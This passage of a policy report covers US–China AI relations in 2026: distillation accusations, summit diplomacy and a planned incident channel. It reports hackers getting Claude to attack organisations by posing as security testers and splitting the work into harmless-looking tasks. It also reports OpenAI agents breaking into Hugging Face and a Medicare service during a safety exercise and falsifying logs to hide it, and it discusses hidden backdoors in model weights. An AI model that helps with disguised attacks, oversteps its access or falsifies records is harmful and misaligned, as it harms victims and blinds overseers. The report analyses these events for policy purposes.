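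Small differences in these estimates matter because some Americans treat the lead as the longest delay their country can safely accept. Amodei has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese ones will overtake them. On that reasoning, an eight-month lead would allow a six-month pause, but a four-month lead would not. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks better numbers alone won't help, because fear of losing leads people to pick out evidence of Chinese success.

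### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. American companies accuse Chinese developers of secretly distilling Claude and GPT. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) noted that Anthropic had consistently supported export restrictions on China.

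In September Anthropic published much larger numbers and named at least seven Chinese developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
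| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

More than 3,500 accounts linked to Alibaba used the same fixed prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic took this as proof of a single coordinated effort, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days and presenting Claude's answers to them as Kimi's.

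Two days earlier, the NSA, CISA and FBI had named six companies and said distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation.

Moonshot replied that Kimi K3 had improved through changes to its architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations against the company entirely unfounded. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not reply when Axios asked about this in June for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

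The whole accusation is true only if the accounts existed, they belonged to the named companies, their answers were used in training, and that training explains much of the models' ability. Anthropic's records should be strong evidence that the accounts existed. The shared prompt suggests that one organisation ran the accounts attributed to Alibaba, but it does not show which organisation. The evidence is weakest on how much the Chinese models gained from the training.

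If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million of them would contain 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the amount used to train DeepSeek's V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but it is a lot for post-training, which improves the model at particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that distillation mainly affects this later stage. The timing of Kimi K3 fits his view. The three agencies accuse Moonshot of training K3 on large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic introduced Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out.

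Post-training can produce large gains. In its notes on *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. No one can tell from the weights alone whether the post-training data came from Claude or from Z.ai's own work.

The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases roughly half of that lead. If it got the second figure by comparing the expected lead with the actual one, it may have credited distillation with gains that, as Moonshot claims, came from better architecture.

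Outsiders could check parts of this. Anthropic could show a sample of its logs and payment records to a laboratory that both countries trust. Researchers can also compare a Chinese open-weight model's answers with Claude's, but resemblance is weak evidence because the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

The Chinese government is better placed than any other outsider to investigate the forwarded requests. According to Anthropic, some of the exchanges contained sensitive information, including from people linked to states. If the company is right, Chinese developers have been sending their customers' sensitive information to an American company, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to want to stop them.

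### An espionage campaign and a backdoor

In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had discovered the campaign in September and expressed high confidence in the attribution. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. They broke into a small number of the targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

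Beijing regularly denies sponsoring hackers. Security researchers outside China complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that other defenders would need to look for the same intruders. The victims could confirm the break-ins by comparing their records with Anthropic's. Establishing who employed the attackers would be much harder, because addresses and working hours are only indirect evidence.

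Anthropic's admission that its own product carried out the attacks was embarrassing, which makes its account somewhat more credible. But the admission also advertised how capable the product was, and it is evidence only that the attacks took place, not that the Chinese state ordered them.

China has made an accusation in return. According to Xiao, the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its employees from using the model. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The word usually implies that someone put it there on purpose, whereas most vulnerabilities are mistakes. Xiao does not describe the flaw or mention a reply from Anthropic.

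Whether anyone could verify the claim depends on where the backdoor is. Some of Anthropic's software, such as its programming tool Claude Code, runs on the customer's computer. If the backdoor is in that software, an independent analyst could take the program apart and record what it sends over the network. If the backdoor is in the model or on Anthropic's servers, outsiders can observe only how Claude behaves.

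Alibaba's ban on Claude gives some support to Anthropic's claim that people at Alibaba had access to it, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A company has little reason to ban a product that its employees aren't using. However, the ban does not show that anyone at Alibaba used Claude for distillation.

American legislators have a similar fear about Chinese models. The House committees warn that these models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Access to the weights helps testers run a model as often as they like without its developer knowing. But nobody can yet inspect a large model's weights and rule out a hidden response to some rare phrase.

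### What joint tests could settle

Jointly designed tests could settle much of the argument about what Chinese open-weight models can do. American and Chinese testers could confirm that they had identical copies of GLM-5.3 by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the files. They could still get different results, however. CAISI took part in both of the American evaluations of July 2026, yet GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in one and 24% in the other, probably because the set-ups differed.

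Secrecy would be harder to resolve. A private test such as PortBench is useful because developers can't train on it, but Chinese officials have no reason to accept the result of a test they can't see. If CAISI shared the questions, they might reach Chinese developers. The two sides could instead write new tasks together shortly before each test and publish them afterwards. This would be expensive because each set could be used for only one round of testing.

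Joint tests can show only a limited amount about the lag, because measuring it means comparing two models and usually only one of them is open. CAISI measures the cyber skills of American models with their outer safeguards switched off, by arrangement with the companies. Chinese testers who gained access to the public versions would meet refusals and underestimate what the models can do. They would have to trust CAISI's figures or rely on a third country. UK AISI already tests models from both countries, but Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral. Tests of finished models also would not show how much DeepSeek spent, whose answers Moonshot trained on, or who used Claude to attack thirty organisations.

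On the first level, naming the hazard, the two sides agree only that criminals could misuse a powerful open-weight model. Each accuses the other of distillation and backdoors. The second level requires both sides to accept the same evidence, and the case of GLM-5.3 has come closest to that. Z.ai reported that its model's cyber skills had grown faster than expected. According to the House committees, NIST called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. But this agreement is between a Chinese company and an American institute, and the Chinese government has not endorsed either finding.

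The two countries have no common threshold or commitment to act, and their developers have responded very differently to similar abilities. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public. Z.ai warned in August about GLM-5.3's hacking ability and delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House committees estimate that anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

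## From the Mythos model to the Shenzhen summit: the government talks of 2026

The United States and China restarted official talks on AI in 2026, after a two-year gap. Their presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By the start of December, both governments had confirmed in writing that they would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the presidents agreed on much more, including human involvement in military decisions, but they are the only source for most of this.

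### A model that worried the Treasury

By the spring of 2026, the best American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Geopolitechs explains that Mythos caused particular alarm because it could reportedly also turn flaws into working attacks quickly. An attacker often needs to chain several flaws together, such as one that lets him run his own code on a machine and another that gives the code an administrator's powers. This had been slow work for skilled people.

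Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic said it could not publish many details because most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched or within the period that finders allow for repairs. Later tests supported the company's claims. In July, CAISI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks that exploit browser flaws. In CAISI's joint tests with the UK AI Security Institute, the two strongest American models usually completed a long attack on a simulated network.

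Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned early on that AI could be used to attack American banks at scale and urged the financial sector to prepare, Singer reports. Banks are the Treasury's business, which helps explain how a finance minister came to lead talks on AI safety.

The evidence that Mythos changed minds in Washington is circumstantial but fairly good. The White House had shown little interest in an AI dialogue with China before April, and within weeks of the model's release a Treasury official put AI on the agenda for the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs suggests three reasons why such a model would make American officials want China involved, none of which requires much trust. If Washington reviews powerful models before release, American companies lose time, so Washington would like Chinese companies to face similar reviews. If it restricts a dangerous model while a Chinese developer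 publishes an equivalent, criminals will use the Chinese one. And it might want both countries to rule out certain uses, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure.

The second reason depends on how soon a Chinese equivalent would appear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos. In September, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos at building complete attacks, so the gap in that important skill was slightly less than six months.

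The effect of Mythos is harder to see in Beijing. In May, an essay from CICIR, the think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, cited Mythos as an example of the risks governments had to manage. But prominent Chinese figures had asked for talks before the model became public. AI Safety in China records that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for official talks to resume, and that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. Mythos may have made the subject more pressing for Chinese leaders, but it probably changed American policy more than Chinese policy.

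Governments also want agreements to announce at summits, so AI might have reached the agenda without Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported in early May that the talks could cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors with open-source tools, the only one of the three problems that Mythos had made urgent.

### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

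Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. He gave no agenda. Bessent called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment, and said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors.

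SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a worry the two countries shared. That may well be true, but only Bessent called it the purpose of the talks. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly before the summit, saying that the two sides should "check brakes before setting off".

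In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The only confirmed result on AI was an agreement to meet. Liu observed that Washington promoted deals after the summit, while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

Singer had been more hopeful on the eve of the summit. He argued that the two sides could now have a conversation that had been impossible in 2024, because China had begun to take extreme risks seriously. His best evidence was that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had designed its own tests for such risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called the results similar to his company's. A shared assessment would need just this kind of agreement between an American developer and a Chinese state-backed laboratory working separately. But the comparison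 was one executive's remark, and neither government has adopted either set of results.

Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they would take place before Xi's autumn visit. The talks began on 20 September, about 18 weeks after Trump left Beijing.

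According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. But the presidents had agreed to hold the talks two months before the conference, so the partnerships can't explain why the talks were arranged.

### New York and Washington in September

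A few days before he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told Axios that he wanted to discuss how to avoid shared risks and keep the two countries' systems from splitting apart, and that he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models (Guancha, *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”*, 2026). Including both was sensible, because a discussion of open-weight models alone would have been mostly about China's companies. Beijing was willing to discuss the risks of AI, but in the same week its foreign ministry rejected calls from American AI companies for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic".

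The organisers had set aside several hours in total for AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters. On Sunday 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. By Monday morning Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Later that day 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent had told CNBC the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline.

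Bessent spoke about the channel first, and China confirmed it within about a week. This gives some reason to believe his later statements about what the Chinese side accepted.

On 24 September China's Ministry of Commerce announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They had already held talks in Geneva in 2024, but not as part of the trade consultations. After the Washington summit each government published its own account of what it had agreed. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as Berkowitz and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) describe it, with the Chinese ministry's statement of 28 September, as Global Times reports it.

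| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or "SI", which both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Who runs it | Not mentioned | Bessent and He, within the trade consultations |
| Meetings so far | Refers only to the next one | First session already held |
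| Next meeting | By November 2026 | Before the end of November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Purpose of the channel | To help defuse serious incidents | Not mentioned |

The two accounts agree on the main points and differ most visibly in their name for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", yet three days later the Chinese ministry was still writing "AI". Chinese officials may have agreed only that the Americans could use the new term.

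The choice of name could matter if anyone had to apply the text. A break-in by one of today's agents would not be an "SI incident" if "superintelligence" had its specialist meaning. Trump's officials probably don't intend that exclusion, since they use the term for AI in general. "AI-related incidents" could include a fault in a single clinic's diagnostic tool. The American account refers to serious incidents, which rules out trivial cases, but it doesn't define "serious".

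Neither account names any risk. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but the two governments did not include that aim when they wrote down what they had agreed. The September agreement is less specific about hazards than the declaration both countries endorsed at Bletchley Park in 2023.

### Testing practices and a chip rule

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the most technical description of the dialogue so far. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, and he told his audience to have no illusions about their differences.

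Singer had recommended this subject in May. He suggested that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would not let them share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Under those limits, American testers might explain how long they give a model to work on a task, which tools they allow it and how they choose the experts who grade its answers, but they would not share the test questions.

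Such an exchange could improve tests in both countries, but it would give neither side evidence about the other's models. It would help a shared assessment mainly later, when results conflict, because testers who know each other's methods can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the procedures. Washington would also have to decide what CAISI may say, after reportedly telling it in June to pause publishing its evaluations.

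Six days after the speech, and three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, The Straits Times reports. Earlier controls had focused mainly on sales, so a Chinese developer that could not buy a restricted chip could still train a model on chips in another country and download the result. Bessent said after the summit that "the remote access has been curtailed".

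On 1 December, China's Ministry of Commerce, which had announced the AI dialogue, condemned the rules on remote access and advanced semiconductors as an attempt to suppress China's AI development. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, the ministry also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft without any factual basis. Bessent, who leads the talks meant to reduce the risks of AI, also runs the department that sanctions Chinese AI companies. A Chinese official who already suspected that safety was a pretext for containment would find plenty of support for that view here.

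The opposite interpretation is that Washington was keeping the two subjects apart. Singer argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for promises on safety, and it acted as he advised. Xi still met Trump and talked about AI despite the timing.

### What Bessent says the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). On CNBC the next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI. He put it in three ways, all quoted by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*:

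- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Suppose a general approves an attack on an enemy's coastal defences, and software then chooses 400 targets and fires at them without further human approval. The attack satisfies the third rule, because a human launched the operation. It breaks the first, because the software made hundreds of military decisions without a human. Whether it satisfies the second depends on whether the "action" is the whole attack or each strike. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question about Bessent's announcement and notes that the administration has not answered it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed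 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

The Chinese account is much more general. Xinhua reported that Xi urged Trump to cooperate with China on reducing AI's security risks and keeping the technology under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Xinhua's report also describes what Xi said, not what the two men agreed. Xi was repeating an established position, having told the Shanghai conference in July that AI must always remain under human control. His words are consistent with Bessent's version but do not confirm it.

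No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports. The three leaders were only reaffirming an old statement. A new rule about military AI would have needed negotiation, which perhaps nobody had done.

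Something similar happened in 2024, after Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House reported that both leaders had stressed the need for care in developing military AI, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Chinese account omitted this but included the narrower sentence about nuclear weapons. Two American administrations have now announced agreement with Xi on military AI in general, and both times China has published less. Beijing may prefer not to put limits on its own forces in writing, even when Xi is willing to endorse the principle in conversation.

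Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He did not say what the guardrails or regulations were. The White House did not reply when the Epoch Times asked about the agreement. At the APEC summit, Trump had called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching, according to VOA.

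American military plans are compatible with only some of Bessent's wording. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. The command could follow a rule that a human must launch every major operation, but it would have much more trouble following one that required a human to take part in every military decision. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human responsibility and judgement in the use of military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

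Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council thinks officials still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA. Chinese experts have made compatible proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, and warned that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed risk-assessment procedures. Such work would show whether American and Chinese officers mean the same thing by human involvement.

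Bessent also falsely claimed in the CNBC interview that any AI-based attack comes from "predominantly Chinese" foreign models. Anthropic has said that intruders used Claude against about thirty organisations in 2025, and agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026. If Bessent made the same claim to He Lifeng, the two could hardly agree on how often such attacks happen or what causes them.

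The table separates what both governments have confirmed from what only one has reported.

| Claim | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments will hold an AI dialogue | White House fact sheet | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| They will open a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Commerce ministry |
| The talks aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, in May | No matching statement |
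| They will exchange testing practices | Bessent's November speech | No matching statement |
| Humans must take part in major military decisions | Bessent, on television | A general call for human control of AI |
| They will work together on moderate regulation | Trump, to Fox News | No matching statement |

### The round expected on 27 November

In September the two governments promised another AI session by the end of November. Taiwan's United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November. It reported that both sides had formally confirmed the meeting and that their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants, partly online.

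There appears to be no public report that the meeting took place. Neither government seems to have described it or announced a postponement. A small session between officials could have passed unnoticed, but in September the Chinese ministry announced the first round the day after the trade consultations ended. The lack of an announcement this time makes it more likely that the round was delayed or that little happened.

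The two governments might also count Shenzhen as the promised session. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and the incident channel, and in his November speech he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither side has said that He and Bessent held a separate session on AI there, so it is unclear whether the governments met their deadline.

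At the beginning of December 2026, Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States was due to host in Miami later that month. If both governments accept what Bessent described on television, the summit would be an obvious place to put it in writing.

### A first step, a trade deal or an intelligence operation

Optimists in both the United States and China see the talks as the start of something more substantial. Other observers see them as a by-product of trade diplomacy, or as a way for each side to learn about the other's AI.

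A lot of evidence supports the trade explanation. The officials in charge are trade negotiators, and they discussed AI in the same few hours as rare earths. The Chinese ministry's announcement listed the first session after other items, including tariff cuts, new trade and investment boards and the extension of an earlier truce. InfoCom reports that the September package also contained tariff relief on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a working group on farm products. An AI dialogue costs neither government any revenue, so negotiators could easily add it to such a package.

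But Washington probably didn't treat AI only as trade leverage, because it kept chip controls out of the September talks instead of letting Beijing bargain over them, then tightened them in November. Trade also doesn't explain why Bessent chose an incident channel and model testing as the subjects. The trade talks determined who met and when, but the Americans probably raised these subjects because they were worried about models like Mythos.

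Linking the AI talks to trade has a practical advantage because the trade teams meet regularly and report to both presidents. The AI session took place during their eighth round of consultations. The 2024 dialogue had no such arrangement and never met again. But a serious quarrel over tariffs or chips could now stop the AI talks too, and neither team's leader is an expert on testing models.

Both sides fear intelligence gathering. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts worry that joint tests would let Americans collect information about Chinese AI companies and sensitive government or industrial data. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's weights and training data unacceptable. But a test that examines only a model's answers leaves doubts about what else the model can do. Singer's list of things Americans should not share reflects a similar caution, and he wants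 the government to work closely with AI companies so that officials do not reveal secrets by accident. Jeannette Chu, the former export control attaché, has openly defended talks as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities.

The talks so far, a few hours between finance and trade officials, would have told an intelligence service something about the other side's priorities but almost nothing about its models. Suspicion of spying will matter more if testers start to meet. A Chinese tester could reasonably explain how her laboratory grades a biology test, but she would become wary if the Americans asked for an unreleased model's results.

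Chinese officials have other reasons to keep the dialogue small. Geopolitechs reports concern that an exclusive arrangement with Washington would undercut China's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations. Many Chinese observers also doubt that American promises would survive Congress or a change of president. China would have little to lose if a later administration abandoned an exchange of testing practices, but much more if it abandoned an agreement to delay a model.

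Whether the talks are a first step depends on what follows. Between May and September, the two governments made modest progress, going from promising talks to holding a meeting and agreeing on a channel. But by early December they had published nothing about AI that went beyond the September agreement. A meeting attended by people who test models would be better evidence of progress than another statement from the presidents.

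### How far the two governments have got

Officials in both countries have named AI misuse and the loss of human control as dangers, so the talks address hazards that pass the first test. The agreements add no specific hazards, because their text refers only to "risks". Military AI is a doubtful case because Bessent says both presidents accept that machines should not act alone in major operations, while the Chinese account mentions only human control in general.

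On the second test, the dialogue has produced no evidence accepted by both governments. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices would help them reach that level, but Beijing has not publicly agreed to it.

The third test requires a threshold. Washington has referred to "serious" incidents and "major" military operations. Each word implies a threshold, but neither government has specified one.

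The incident channel comes closest to passing the fourth test, because both governments have promised in writing to set it up. But neither published text requires anyone to use it after a particular kind of event, or sets out how soon a warning must come or what it must contain.

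## The planned incident channel, tested against the agent intrusions of 2026

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, and the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither victim was Chinese, and Washington and Beijing only agreed to set up their incident channel in September. But such a channel should be able to handle intrusions like these, and their dates make it possible to work out what American officials could have told Beijing, and how soon, if the victim had been in China.

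### What the governments have published

Each government described the channel in a single sentence, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but neither government's sentence includes that condition.

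In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that either government would be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. These questions remained unanswered after the presidents met in Shenzhen two days later.

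As Bessent describes the channel, the country whose model was involved sends the notice. This suits a closed American model, which runs on servers its developer can monitor, but it suits open-weight models badly. If a gang in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack a bank in Ohio, the developer cannot see what the gang is doing, and Beijing may well learn of the attack from the news.

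The channel also has no means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Washington probably wants to keep it voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

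### What a working channel needs

A government cannot pass on incidents that its companies have not reported to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since introduced one, but its reports go to state officials, who have no part in the channel. On paper, Beijing is therefore better placed than Washington to learn about its own companies' accidents.

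A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that reports arrive. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes among its main findings that organisations detect incidents too late, that the capacity to respond exists only on paper, and that it is difficult to give companies an incentive to disclose.

The two governments also need to define an "incident" and set a threshold. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

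The most precise definition comes from *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their definition covers a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies each proposed trigger to the two intrusions, as if the victims had been similar organisations in China.

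| Proposed trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics service |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Doubtful | No |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Doubtful | No |
| Threat to national security (American proposal) | Doubtful | Possibly, since the system belonged to a government |

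Triolo's trigger would cover both cases, but it might produce so many notices that nobody reads them carefully. The narrower triggers would not require Washington to disclose that an American agent had been inside a Chinese government health system.

The people at each end of the channel have to understand the messages they receive. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with support from CAISI, the government's testing centre. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The State Department has relevant experience hosting the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Moscow. But Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the AI dialogue, are trade negotiators, so they would have to hand over the channel or recruit technical staff of their own.

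A standard message format would save time and reduce mistranslation. Elmgren and Koh recommend building one from existing templates, such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). After a break-in, the first message could give the time, the internet addresses the agent used, the systems it reached, the name of its operator and whether it was still running. It should also list what the sender does not yet know. Elmgren and Koh would keep the line in regular use between emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for a habit of talking.

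Finally, the sender needs protection for what it discloses. Suppose an agent got into a Chinese company through an unknown flaw in widely used software. Describing the flaw would help the company close it, but would also show Chinese intelligence a way into every other organisation that runs the software. The sender could not check a promise to use the information only for defence. It could first share the addresses the victim should block, then describe the flaw once the software's maker had released a fix. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

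### Nine days in July

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. Nearly 700 agents took part during what VOA calls a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to hide their activity. If they had attacked a similar Chinese site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, Washington could have told Beijing the following.

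| Date | What people knew | What Washington could have told Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking | Nothing |
| 16 July | The victim had announced an attack by someone unknown | That it was asking American companies to check their systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents | Who ran the agents, what had probably happened and what OpenAI was doing to contain them |

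Even if OpenAI had told the government at once and officials had passed on the message the same day, the earliest useful warning would have come nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. That was too late to help the victim stop the intrusion, but the warning could still have discouraged retaliation.

The channel might have been more useful for asking questions. On 16 July, Chinese officials could have sent Washington the addresses the attackers had used and asked whether any American company recognised them. CAISI already has testing agreements with five leading developers and could have contacted each of them. OpenAI might then have found its runaway agents before 20 July. Bessent has described a way for one side to report its own incidents, so the two governments would have to add a procedure for the victim to ask about an attack.

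Chinese officials would also want to know whether the NSA was responsible, and American officials would have trouble answering. If they denied every operation that was not theirs, refusing to comment on one would effectively confirm that it was, so intelligence services prefer to comment on none. Elmgren and Koh try to avoid this problem by keeping attribution and clearly hostile incidents out of the channel. But a government that has just found foreign agents in its networks doesn't yet know whether the incident is hostile. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

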